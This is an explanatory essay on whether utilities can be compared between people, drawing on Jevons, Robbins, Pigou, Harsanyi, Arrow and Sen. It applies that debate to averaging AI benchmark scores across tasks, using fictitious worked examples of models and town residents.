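# Interpersonal comparability of utilities and the averaging of benchmark scores

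## Utilities, scores and the scales they are measured on

Interpersonal comparability of utility is the question of whether one person's gains can be weighed against another's losses on a common scale. A utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an option, or how well off the option makes that person. Utilitarians rank policies by adding up everyone's utilities. This treats a unit of one person's utility as equal to a unit of another's, and economists have long disputed whether that is justified. People who evaluate AI systems do a similar sum when they average a system's scores on different kinds of tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the economists' objection to those averages.

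A small table of fictitious numbers shows the difficulty. It gives the percentage of items that three AI models each got right on three tests. Exam has four-option multiple-choice questions, Coding has programming problems, and Proofs has problems that require a mathematical proof.

| Model | Exam | Coding | Proofs | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 48 | 10 | 148 | 49.3 |
| B | 80 | 56 | 11 | 147 | 49.0 |
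| C | 70 | 40 | 25 | 135 | 45.0 |

Model A comes first, with a total one point higher than B's. It scores ten points higher than B on Exam, eight lower on Coding and one lower on Proofs.

Now suppose the people who run Exam had marked it out of 50. The Exam scores become 45, 40 and 35. No model has answered any question differently, and A is still as far ahead of B on Exam as B is ahead of C. But the totals are now 103 for A, 107 for B and 100 for C, so B comes first.

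The same thing happens with people. Suppose a town can build a library, a swimming pool or a car park. Ines's utilities for the three plans are 10, 3 and 0, and Tom's are 2, 8 and 0 (both residents are also fictitious). The library wins with a total of 12, against 11 for the pool. If we halve Ines's utilities to 5, 1.5 and 0, the pool wins by 9.5 to 7. Whether the halved numbers still describe the same Ines depends on what a utility measures.

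### Two meanings of "utility"

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness, as Broome (1991) points out in *Utility*, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Modern economists use the word in two further ways, and Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that they often switch between them without noticing.

"Utility" can mean a person's well-being or a numerical representation of their preferences. Economists who judge policies often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everybody's utilities, and they call that function utilitarian when it is a plain sum. Utilitarianism is a view about people's good, so the sum has to use utility in the first sense, as an amount of good. In the second sense, one option has a higher utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. Utility in this sense may not measure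 well-being, because people may prefer what is bad for them or prefer something for another person's sake.

On the preference reading, the numbers contain very little information if we know only what Ines would choose when she is certain of what she will get. She would take the library over the pool and the pool over the car park. The numbers 10, 3 and 0 represent that ranking, but so do 10, 9 and 0, or 1,000, 3 and −5. Such a utility is called ordinal because it carries information about order but not about the size of differences.

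Arithmetic on ordinal utilities is not meaningful, even for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options with utilities 2 and 4, the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Since only the order matters, we can replace the 5 with a 10. The second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3, though the person's preferences among the four options have not changed.

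We can learn about differences in utility by asking about gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The encyclopedia explains it with an example in which you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A lottery will send you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until you no longer care whether you get the lottery or a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If this happens at three quarters, and we give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, then Bangkok gets ¾, because that is the average payoff of the lottery you find equally good.

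We chose the 0 and the 1 arbitrarily. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, we would have had to give Bangkok 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average, or expected, value of a utility function. The first two conditions are that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences do not run in a circle. The third is that, for any option between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option. The fourth is that mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which of them the person prefers. The utility function is fixed up to a positive affine transformation, so replacing every number u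 by a·u + b, with a greater than zero, gives a function that represents the same preferences. Utility of this kind is cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

On the preference reading, this answers the question about Ines. If her utilities are 10 for the library, 3 for the pool and 0 for the car park, she would swap the pool for any lottery that gives more than a 30 per cent chance of the library and the car park otherwise. She would do the same if they were 5, 1.5 and 0. Both sets of numbers describe her equally well, but the town's best plan is the library under the first set and the pool under the second. Knowing that Tom feels the same as she does about some lottery would not help. The encyclopedia gives the example of two people who could both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff,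 though the trips range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected the idea that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being in a 1951 passage that Broome quotes with approval. Arrow observed that we could square every number on the scale and describe the same behaviour by saying that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is more convenient for describing choice under risk, but Arrow saw no ethical significance in that convenience.

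Utility can fail to measure well-being even when a person's preferences seem reasonable. Suppose that a person's well-being on some day is the number of hours they spend on philosophy, and that they would rather have one certain hour than toss a coin for two hours or none. Then their utility must rise more from no hours to one than from one to two, although their well-being rises equally. The assumption that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad in itself, which Broome calls "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", rules out such cases. The economist John Harsanyi took utilities derived from lotteries as measures of what matters to people. Broome thinks that Harsanyi's argument for this relies on the ambiguity of the word "utility", but adds that Harsanyi's own work supplied a better argument.

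The theory of preference allows us to halve Ines's numbers, but it does not imply that her well-being has no definite size relative to Tom's. That claim needs separate arguments.

### Kinds of scale

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to measure sensations, and the vocabulary that they developed covers both utilities and test scores. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to classify scales by the changes we can make to the numbers while they still do their job. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, made the classification exact and added the absolute scale, on which no change at all is permissible. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts, the main types are these:

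| Scale | Permitted change | Everyday example | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, by which scratches which | This mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Today's rise was twice yesterday's |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Mass in grams or pounds | This parcel weighs twice as much as that one |
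| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room | There are seven people here |

Utility from choices under certainty belongs in the first row. Utility from lotteries belongs in the second, next to temperature.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale, so a false statement can be meaningful. If two days have maximum temperatures of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the first figure is 1.10 times the second. In Celsius the figures are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. The claim that the first day's figure is 1.10 times the second's is therefore not meaningful, because its truth depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

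Suppes and Zinnes show that whether numbers on an interval scale can be meaningfully added depends on the whole statement in which the sum occurs. The rule people sometimes learn, that such numbers do not add, is therefore too crude. "The maximum temperatures of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" is meaningless on an interval scale because its truth depends on where the zero is. It is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, but false if the zero is moved so that they become 0, 1 and 1. "January's mean maximum was higher than February's" is meaningful on the same scale, because a new zero shifts both means by the same amount and a new unit multiplies both by the same factor, so the warmer month stays warmer.

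Suppes and Zinnes give weight plus height as an example of a bad sum. The claim that each person's weight and height add up to the same constant can hold in pounds and inches but fail in kilograms and inches, because changing the unit of weight rescales only one part of the sum. They point out that if both units were fixed and only the zero points could change, the claim would be meaningful, since shifting either zero would only change the constant.

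In the table of models, adding 20 points to every Exam score changes the totals to 168, 167 and 155 but keeps the order the same, because each model gains the same amount. Halving the Exam scores reversed A and B because it reduced A's ten-point advantage on Exam but left its deficits on the other two tests unchanged. A ranking by totals therefore depends on how the units of the tests compare, but not on where each test has its zero.

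Stevens did not insist on these rules. Strictly, nobody should take a mean of numbers from an ordinal scale, and he thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. But he conceded that psychologists took such means anyway, with fruitful results in many cases, and that a ban "would probably serve no good purpose". He advised drawing conclusions cautiously, since these means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This advice is sensible but limited, because A's mean is a third of a point above B's, and slightly unequal steps would be enough to erase that lead.

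### Benchmarks and what their scores measure

A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare AI models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem that defines what the model has to predict, a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models by score. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number, called the score. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent.

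Many newer benchmarks bundle several such tests. Here each component test, with its own questions and metric, is called a task, so Exam, Coding and Proofs are three tasks of one benchmark. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) describes a benchmark as a collection of datasets, task-specific metrics, and a criterion for summarizing overall performance. The usual criterion is the mean score, which is the sum of a model's scores on the n tasks divided by n. Zhang and Hardt call a benchmark of this type cardinal. They cite the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that ranks models by average accuracy. An ordinal benchmark keeps only the order of the models on each task and combines those orders.

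These labels describe what information the combining rule uses, not what type of scale the scores are on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) draws the same distinction in a formal setting where every score lies between 0 and 1. A rule can treat such numbers as cardinal whether or not the differences between them mean anything. Scales with the same endpoints also need not have the same unit, so ten points on one benchmark may not be worth ten points on another. Exam and Proofs both run from 0 to 100, but a model that picks its answers at random will get about 25 on Exam and almost 0 on Proofs.

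One objection is that a percentage of correct answers comes from counting, which gives an absolute scale, so the scores cannot be halved. Writing 45 for A on Exam would mean that A got 45 per cent of the questions right, which is untrue. The mean score also has a clear meaning on this view. It is the chance of a correct answer to a question picked at random from one of the three tasks, itself picked at random, which is 49.3 per cent for A and 49.0 per cent for B.

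The reply is correct, but few people read a leaderboard to learn about that lottery. Most want to know which model is more capable or more useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a score as a measurement, and hold that each conclusion drawn from it needs its own assumptions. Even using a model's error on the test questions to infer its expected error on new questions of the same kind requires that the test data be independent of the model (so the model must not have trained on them), that the questions be independent draws from a single source, and that there be enough of them. Conclusions about a broader ability need further assumptions. If 90 is meant to represent an amount of knowledge or skill, the count no longer fixes the unit, and it is an open question which row of the table of scales the number belongs in.

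A score can be read as a count of correct answers or as a measure of ability, much as utility can be read as a record of choices or as a measure of well-being. The count and the record of choices are clearly defined, but people who add scores or utilities usually care about ability or well-being. The parallel is imperfect because a count has a unit and a record of choices does not.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to relate their units of utility (quoted in Caradonna and Raines, 2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*). The economist Amartya Sen later sorted the assumptions that might stand in for such a thing, from no comparability to full comparability. For both utilities and benchmark scores, the question is what we must know about the separate scales before a sum across them means anything.

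## Why many economists rejected comparisons between persons, and why others did not

The economists who reject interpersonal comparisons start from the question of how anyone could know the size of another person's utility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economics is a science, and a science may rely only on what people can observe.
2. Choices show us how each person ranks options and lotteries, but they leave the unit of that person's utility open.
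3. We can observe nothing else that relates one person's unit to another's.
4. Therefore the claim that one person gains more than another loses has no scientific standing. It is either meaningless or a value judgement, which is a judgement about what is good or right rather than about what is the case.

The premise about choices is secure, since Ines would accept the same lotteries whether the library is worth 10 to her or 5. Economists disagree about whether choices are the only evidence we have and what would follow if they were.

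### Jevons, Pareto and Robbins

William Stanley Jevons was one of the founders of marginalism, the approach that explains prices by the value people place on a little more of each good. Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, treated the mind as a balance that weighs its own pleasures and pains. When someone has bought enough of a good, a little more of it would give them the same pleasure as the money it costs. Jevons saw no way to compare feelings between two minds. He argued that if one mind felt everything a thousand times more strongly than another, nobody could ever discover the difference.

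Jevons also thought that economists did not need the comparison, because a person weighs each motive only against other motives in the same mind. That is reasonable for explaining prices, but not for judging policies. Jevons nevertheless had "no hesitation" in accepting the utilitarian theory of morals, which seems hard to apply if nobody can compare one mind with another.

Jevons believed that people might differ in susceptibility in ways we could never find out, but the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto believed that there was nothing to find out. Pareto replaced "utility" with "ophelimity", a word he hoped would carry no moral associations. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) quotes a passage in which he called the ophelimities of two people "heterogeneous quantities" and wrote that a sum of them "is an expression which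 has no meaning". He departed from this view when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society, where he assumed that someone had solved the problem of comparison.

The British economist Lionel Robbins did most to make doubt about comparing different people's utilities orthodox. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a familiar argument for redistribution. Its proponents started from the premise that the more of something a person has, the less they value another unit of it, and applied this to income. They concluded that another pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about how one person ranks the uses of a good. He objected to the step from one person at two levels of income to two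 different people. Ines might value a pound less if she became rich, but we cannot infer from this how much a rich Ines would value it compared with a poor Tom.

Robbins supported the objection by contrasting two disagreements. If two economists disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask the person, or offer the goods and watch. But suppose they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking will not help, because A and B may each claim to be more satisfied. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction, and neither can observe the other's mind.

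Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who tells us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We might find this claim hateful, but Robbins thought we could not show it to be false, any more than we could show that our own assumption of equal capacities for satisfaction was true. He thought people in Western democracies make that assumption because it is convenient or because they hold certain moral standards.

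Robbins added that even if we knew that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that a government ought to adopt it. This is correct, but it is a separate point, because it would hold even if we could measure everybody's satisfaction exactly.

In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod replied that the case for free markets also weighs some people's interests against others'. Landlords lost when Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain. Harrod argued that economists could say the community's gain was greater only if they treated individuals as in some sense equal. Robbins answered in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997). He still denied that observation or introspection gives comparisons a scientific foundation. But he was willing to use them in policy as long as economists said openly that they were normative, and he called the practical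 implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender". An article in Mises Wire, published by the free-market Mises Institute, therefore rejects the common belief that Robbins wanted to ban comparisons from welfare economics.

### What the comparisons were for

Utilitarians need to compare people's utilities because they judge policies by total utility. Bentham held that the richer of two people is happier, but that the difference in happiness is smaller than the difference in wealth. Both claims compare one person's happiness with another's, and Drakopoulos remarks that Bentham seems to have thought them too obvious to need a defence.

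In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth wrote that we can no longer avoid comparisons between persons "if there is to be any systematic morality at all". He thought we need them to decide how to distribute goods and whether a small population in comfort is better than a larger one with less. His unit of pleasure was the smallest increase that a person can notice.

Edgeworth did not think that comparisons necessarily favour equality. He likened distribution to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency. If some classes of people get more pleasure than others from the same circumstances, equal shares may not produce the greatest total pleasure. Robbins's visitor also makes a comparison, so someone can accept that comparisons are possible and still oppose redistribution. Edgeworth later wrote that an argument for taxing the rich more heavily has to presuppose a "sympathetic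 comparison of wants and feelings".

Arthur Pigou, who established welfare economics as a separate field, had made the argument for redistribution that Robbins criticised. Answering in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) conceded that nobody can put numbers on satisfactions, but held that one satisfaction can still be greater than another, just as some days would still be hotter than others if someone destroyed every thermometer. He also conceded that choices do not settle comparisons between people. A parent who gives a treat to one son rather than the other has to judge which of them will enjoy it more, and economists face the same problem.

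Pigou thought that without comparisons between persons, economists could still say that a group is better off when one member gets more and nobody gets less, but they could say nothing about transfers between rich and poor.

Pigou was willing to give up Edgeworth's question about population. We can judge a transfer by comparing one person's gain with another's loss. But a new person adds a whole level of satisfaction, which we cannot measure without knowing where zero is. Pigou thought that satisfactions have no zero point, so the question has no answer even in principle.

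### Drakopoulos's puzzle

Drakopoulos set out to explain why governments rely on comparisons that economic theory rules out. People usually justify progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes, by saying that a pound matters less to the rich. National insurance, meaning compulsory schemes that support people during illness or unemployment, favours some groups over others. Economists who use real national income as an indicator of welfare also add up benefits to different people. Yet James Henderson and Richard Quandt stated flatly in a leading textbook of 1971 that interpersonal comparisons are not possible.

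Drakopoulos traces the inconsistency to two traditions. Bentham, John Stuart Mill, Alfred Marshall and Pigou were interested in social questions and accepted comparisons. Their influence was strong when Britain and the United States were introducing income taxes and when Britain passed the National Insurance Act of 1911. Pareto and Robbins wanted economics to resemble the physical sciences. Drakopoulos connects Robbins with logical positivism, a philosophical movement whose members held that a statement is meaningless unless it can be verified or is true by definition, though he does not call Robbins a logical positivist. By the 1940s the second tradition dominated theory, just as governments were expanding the welfare state.

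Drakopoulos sorts the economists who wrote after Robbins into three groups. The first, whose main members were Nicholas Kaldor, John Hicks and Oskar Lange, accepted that comparisons are unscientific and tried to give advice without them. The simplest such advice follows the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Ines and Tom both prefer the library and the pool to the car park, so the principle rules out the car park. It does not settle the choice between the library and the pool, because switching from either one to the other would make Ines or Tom worse off.

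Kaldor and Hicks therefore proposed to approve a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose Ines would pay up to £500 to have the library instead of the pool, and Tom would accept the library in return for £300. The library passes the test. But, as Drakopoulos points out, the test avoids comparisons only if Ines actually pays and Tom accepts the money as full compensation. If she keeps her money, Tom is worse off, and anyone who calls the library an improvement is weighing her gain against his loss. Other economists hoped to write social welfare as a general function of individual welfares, but Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can derive a social ranking from individual rankings alone.

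The second group agreed that comparisons are value judgements and used them anyway. Robbins was a forerunner, since he allowed comparisons in policy. Tibor Scitovsky argued in 1951 that preferring prosperity to depression is also a value judgement, and that economists make it all the time. Drakopoulos also includes the philosopher John Rawls, who doubted that comparisons were scientific but needed them to identify the worst-off people in a society, and Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who explicitly accepted them in their work on taxation.

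The third group, which included Harsanyi, Ian Little, Yew-Kwang Ng and Dennis Robertson, regarded comparisons as part of science. Robertson argued that economists need measurable utility and comparisons to draw conclusions about matters such as taxation.

Drakopoulos concludes that positivism is the wrong approach to such questions, and that economists should abandon it fully and explicitly, at least in collective matters. His evidence does not support a conclusion this strong. Members of a parliament may vote for a progressive tax because they think it fair, and an economist who believes that fairness is a value judgement can describe the tax's effects without contradicting them. National insurance may not require comparing people at all, if everyone would choose to buy the cover for themselves. The history does weaken the position of Kaldor and Hicks, who wanted to give scientific advice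 about policies that have losers without weighing the losses.

*Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics* (Drakopoulos 2022), later published in the Journal of Business Ethics, returns to the puzzle with more examples. A higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers but harms employers and anyone who loses a job as a result. A new road shortens journeys for some people and brings pollution to others. US government agencies routinely assess such projects by cost-benefit analysis, which compares total gains with total losses. These examples are better than the ones from 1989 because economists present cost-benefit analysis as a technical exercise, so they cannot say that they have left the value judgements to politicians.

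The later paper does not use the three groups. In 1989 Drakopoulos saw abandoning positivism as the only way to a solution. In the later paper he argues only that the tension might ease as economists and philosophers challenge positivism, and he singles out Sen and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who denied that facts and values are always separable. He adds that philosophers of science such as Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn have greatly weakened logical positivism's influence, though economics textbooks still reject comparisons.

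This change in philosophy affects the premise that science may rely only on what people can observe. Physicists accept particles that nobody has seen, because theories that include them explain what people do see. On similar grounds, economists could accept a claim about the relative size of two people's satisfactions, but they would need evidence for it.

### Evidence other than choices

Robbins allowed economists to use introspection as well as observation. Drakopoulos thinks that this could allow comparisons between people, and cites the economist Terence Hutchison, who found it contradictory to base consumer theory on comparisons within one mind but reject comparisons between minds. Robbins's examples suggest an answer. Suppose that Tom, who loves swimming, guesses that Ines likes it too. Her behaviour can prove him wrong, but no choice she makes can show whether she enjoys it exactly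 as much as he does.

Pigou argued by analogy. Random groups of people from the same country are, on average, much alike in the features we can test, so we may infer that they are probably much alike in other respects, including how much satisfaction they get from the same goods. He admitted that he could not prove this, but pointed out that nobody can prove that other people exist either. He put the burden of proof on those who claim a difference.

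The argument is about groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds. It does not help the town choose between Ines and Tom, because either of them could be unusual. This matters less for a national tax, since some rich people may get exceptional pleasure from money, but so may some poor people. The argument for redistribution fails only if the rich are on average so much more sensitive that this outweighs their lesser need. Marshall had made a similar assumption when he compared the consumers of tea with the consumers of salt. He held that a shilling's worth of gratification counts the same in both groups only if they come from the same classes and include every variety of temperament.

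In 1955 Harsanyi extended the inference to individuals. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and similar expressive reactions, we are entitled to assume that they derive the same utilities from similar situations. He considered this a factual claim, based on principles of inductive logic. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains that Harsanyi later called the assumption the "similarity postulate" and defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. This is a good reply to Jevons, because scientists do not usually assume a difference that explains nothing, and everything we observe fits equal susceptibility as well as it fits a hidden thousandfold difference.

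The postulate is less useful when people are unlike each other, which is often when comparisons matter. Suppose Ines likes to read and Tom likes to swim. An observer could compare them by asking whether it is better to be Ines, with her tastes, in a town with a library, or Tom, with his tastes, in a town with a pool. Economists call this extended sympathy, and the observer's answers extended preferences. Harsanyi's observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, and adopts each person's preferences completely when imagining that person's life.

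Gandjour argues that neither Harsanyi's model nor its recent successors provide a way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Harsanyi proposed converting everyone's utilities into a common unit, but an observer cannot infer the conversion ratios from people's preferences among lotteries.

The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that we already compare minds whenever we interpret someone's behaviour, because we interpret it by projecting some of our own beliefs and desires onto them. Ruth Weintraub objected that this merely forces us to give everyone a utility scale of the same length. Mauro Rossi revised the idea in 2011, arguing that we can interpret other people only if we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances.

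Gandjour replies that we often have to compare people in different circumstances, and that Rossi's principle then gives us only ratios within each person's scale. If we take the car park as zero, we might learn that Ines values the library about three times as much as the pool, and that Tom values the pool four times as much as the library. We would still not know whose preference was stronger. Rossi's argument also has a more basic limit, since a belief we cannot do without may still be false.

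Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, proposed in 2014 that the observer should rank what happens to another person out of sympathy for them, instead of imagining being them. One of his reasons was that an observer born in 1980 cannot imagine having been born in the first century BC without becoming someone else. Gandjour objects that an observer who follows the person's own preferences will reach the same ranking as one who uses empathy, while an observer who overrides them needs a theory of when this is justified, which Adler does not provide. Gandjour adds that ignoring facts such as a date of birth can bias the judgement, because a physical limitation may seem less serious in the life of someone from an earlier era than it does today.

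Gandjour sometimes describes the comparisons that these models allow as ordinal and sometimes as ratio-scale, although a ratio scale carries far more information. The main objection still holds, since preferences alone do not give us a common unit. But Harsanyi's 1955 argument also used people's expressive reactions and a rule for drawing inferences from them, and Gandjour's objection to the conversion ratios does not refute that argument.

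### Impossible, normative or imprecise

Many writers do not distinguish between the claims that comparisons are impossible, that they are normative and that they are imprecise. Robbins wrote that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", but also that such a comparison is "essentially normative". If comparisons are value judgements, people can make them, though evidence alone will not settle them. In the same chapter he wrote that the assumptions behind redistribution, "whether they are true or false, can never be verified". That would make them statements of fact that we cannot check, which was Jevons's view.

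The economist Murray Rothbard took the claim that such comparisons are impossible furthest. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he argued that equality has no meaning without a unit and that satisfaction has no unit, so economists may not assume equal capacities for satisfaction even as an ethical principle. But we can tell that two children are equally tall by standing them back to back, without a ruler. Jevons himself observed that we do not need units if we can compare quantities directly. Rothbard would therefore also have to show that we cannot compare satisfactions directly, which does not follow from the lack of a unit.

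The economist Peter Hammond defended comparisons as ethical judgements. On this view, saying that a pound is worth more to Tom than to Ines means that it would be better to give it to Tom. Drakopoulos places Hammond in the third group because in 1977 Hammond saw nothing illegitimate in comparing both levels and differences of utility, but the ethical view fits the second group better. It explains how comparisons can be possible without a measuring instrument. It also means that we could not cite the comparison as independent evidence for giving Tom the pound, because the comparison would itself be the judgement that he should have it.

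A normative comparison can be exact. For example, a committee could decide that everyone's utilities must run from 0 to 1 and then calculate their sums to any number of decimal places. A factual comparison can be rough, like a guess at how far away something is.

Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends rough, factual comparisons between persons. You would rather stay as you are than be bitten by a harmless ant, and rather be bitten by the ant than be thrown into boiling water. Your second preference is obviously far stronger than your first. Ng thinks most people would agree that it is also at least a hundred times stronger than his own preference for avoiding the ant bite. Closer cases may be hard to judge, but he distinguishes practical difficulty from impossibility in principle. Little also called comparisons empirical judgements, based on observation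 or introspection.

Ng's example weakens Robbins's argument that comparisons must be conventions because people in different times and places have made such different ones. It is hard to imagine a society that disagrees with Ng about the ant and the boiling water. Jevons could still answer that a person with a tiny fraction of normal susceptibility would also avoid the water. Such a person could exist, but nothing we know about people gives us a reason to believe that one does.

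If comparisons are factual but rough, a total can settle some questions and not others. The library's 12 and the pool's 11 would be too close to rank, but a plan that saved Tom from a serious injury and gave Ines a slightly longer walk would clearly be a net gain. Sen took a position of this kind, which he described as "neither Pigovian precision, nor Robbinsonian rejection" (quoted in Drakopoulos).

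## What a sum of utilities requires: Sen's account of comparability

A sum requires only some kinds of comparison between people. If the town builds the pool instead of the library, Ines loses 7 and Tom gains 6. To rank the two plans by total utility, we need to know whether her loss is bigger than his gain, but not which of them is better off. Sen developed a way to work out which comparisons each rule needs, in response to Arrow's theorem about rules that use no comparisons between people.

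### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's individual rankings of some options into an acceptable overall ranking. His work gave social choice theory its modern form. Sen (1999) describes the field as a general approach to evaluating, and choosing among, alternative social possibilities. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, sets out Arrow's conditions in words:

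1. The rule gives an overall ranking, possibly with ties, for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If one option is better than another for everyone, it is better overall.
3. The overall ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever is better for the others.

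Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose one voter ranks the library above the pool and the pool above the car park, a second ranks them pool, car park, library, and a third ranks them car park, library, pool. Two of the three voters prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the library. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they do not give a ranking.

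The proof of Arrow's theorem is short if there are only two people, neither is ever indifferent between two plans, and the names of the plans make no difference. Suppose Ines prefers the library to the pool and Tom prefers the opposite. If the rule puts the library first, Ines must win every disagreement, because the rule can use only who prefers which plan, and so she is a dictator. If it puts the pool first, Tom is a dictator for the same reason.

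The remaining possibility is a tie. Suppose Ines ranks the plans car park, library, pool, and Tom ranks them pool, car park, library. Both prefer the car park to the library, so the car park is better overall. They disagree about the library and the pool, so those two tie. The car park must then be better than the pool. But Ines and Tom also disagree about the car park and the pool, so the rule contradicts itself by requiring those two to tie.

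### Sen's change to the inputs

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen argued that Arrow's rules fail because they use too little information. A rule that uses only rankings cannot take into account how much anyone gains or loses. Sen proposed rules that use everybody's utility functions instead, and called them social welfare functionals. For the town, the input would be Ines's utilities of 10, 3 and 0 for the library, the pool and the car park, and Tom's of 2, 8 and 0.

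We can restate Arrow's conditions for rules of this kind with utilities in place of rankings. Independence now means that the ranking of two options depends only on everyone's utilities for those two. The restated conditions are consistent, since the plain sum meets all of them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's conclusion.

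The rule should not use every feature of the numbers, because many different sets of utilities describe the same facts, and a ranking should not depend on which set we write down. Sen therefore added a requirement of invariance. We first decide which changes of scale lose no information, and then accept only rules that give the same ranking before and after every such change. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) describes conditions like this as ways of making certain types of information "inadmissible".

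The changes we may make to the utility scales depend on what we can compare. If we know nothing about how Ines's scale relates to Tom's, we may change each separately. If we know their units are equal, we must multiply both scales by the same number when we rescale them. The table gives the main cases, assuming the rule also meets Arrow's other conditions.

| What we can compare | Changes that lose no information | Rules that remain |
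|---|---|---|
| Each person's order only (ordinal, non-comparable) | Any order-preserving change, chosen separately for each person | Dictatorship |
| Each person's own differences (cardinal, non-comparable) | a·u + b, with a and b chosen separately for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels across people (ordinal, level comparable) | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin and leximin, among others |
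| Gains and losses across people (cardinal, unit comparable) | a·u + b, with the same a for everyone but a separate b for each person | The sum, with or without weights |
| Levels, gains and losses across people (cardinal, fully comparable) | a·u + b, with the same a and b for everyone | The sum, maximin, leximin and mixtures of them |

Every a in the table must be greater than zero. Sen also studied partial comparability, in which we know the ratios between people's units only within limits.

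Maximin ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. The worst-off person has 2 under the library, 3 under the pool and 0 under the car park, so maximin selects the pool, although the library has the higher total. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the utility of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

Suppose we can compare only levels. We may then replace 10 with 8.5 wherever it occurs and leave the other numbers alone, because this keeps all the utilities in the same order, both across people and within each person. Maximin still selects the pool. But the totals are now 10.5 for the library and 11 for the pool, so the ranking by sum has changed, and the sum is not an acceptable rule when only levels are comparable.

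Maximin has the opposite weakness. If we can compare only gains and losses, we may add 20 to all of Tom's utilities. The totals become 32, 31 and 20, in the same order as before. The lowest utilities become 10 for the library, 3 for the pool and 0 for the car park, so maximin now selects the library.

With full comparability, neither change is permitted, and both rules are acceptable, as are compromises between them. For example, if we rank plans by the average of the mean utility and the lowest utility, the library gets 4 and the pool 4.25. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997), a survey of results about such rules, includes a theorem by Kevin Roberts that describes the whole family. Each rule in the family adds a term to the mean utility. The term depends on how far each person's utility is from the mean, and it doubles if all those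 distances double.

The ranking of the three AI models can depend on the choice. Their totals put A first, B second and C third. Their worst scores, all on Proofs, are 10, 11 and 25 respectively, so maximin, which ranks models by their worst score, reverses that order. Adding 100 points to every Proofs score would not change the order of the totals, but maximin would then put B first and C last.

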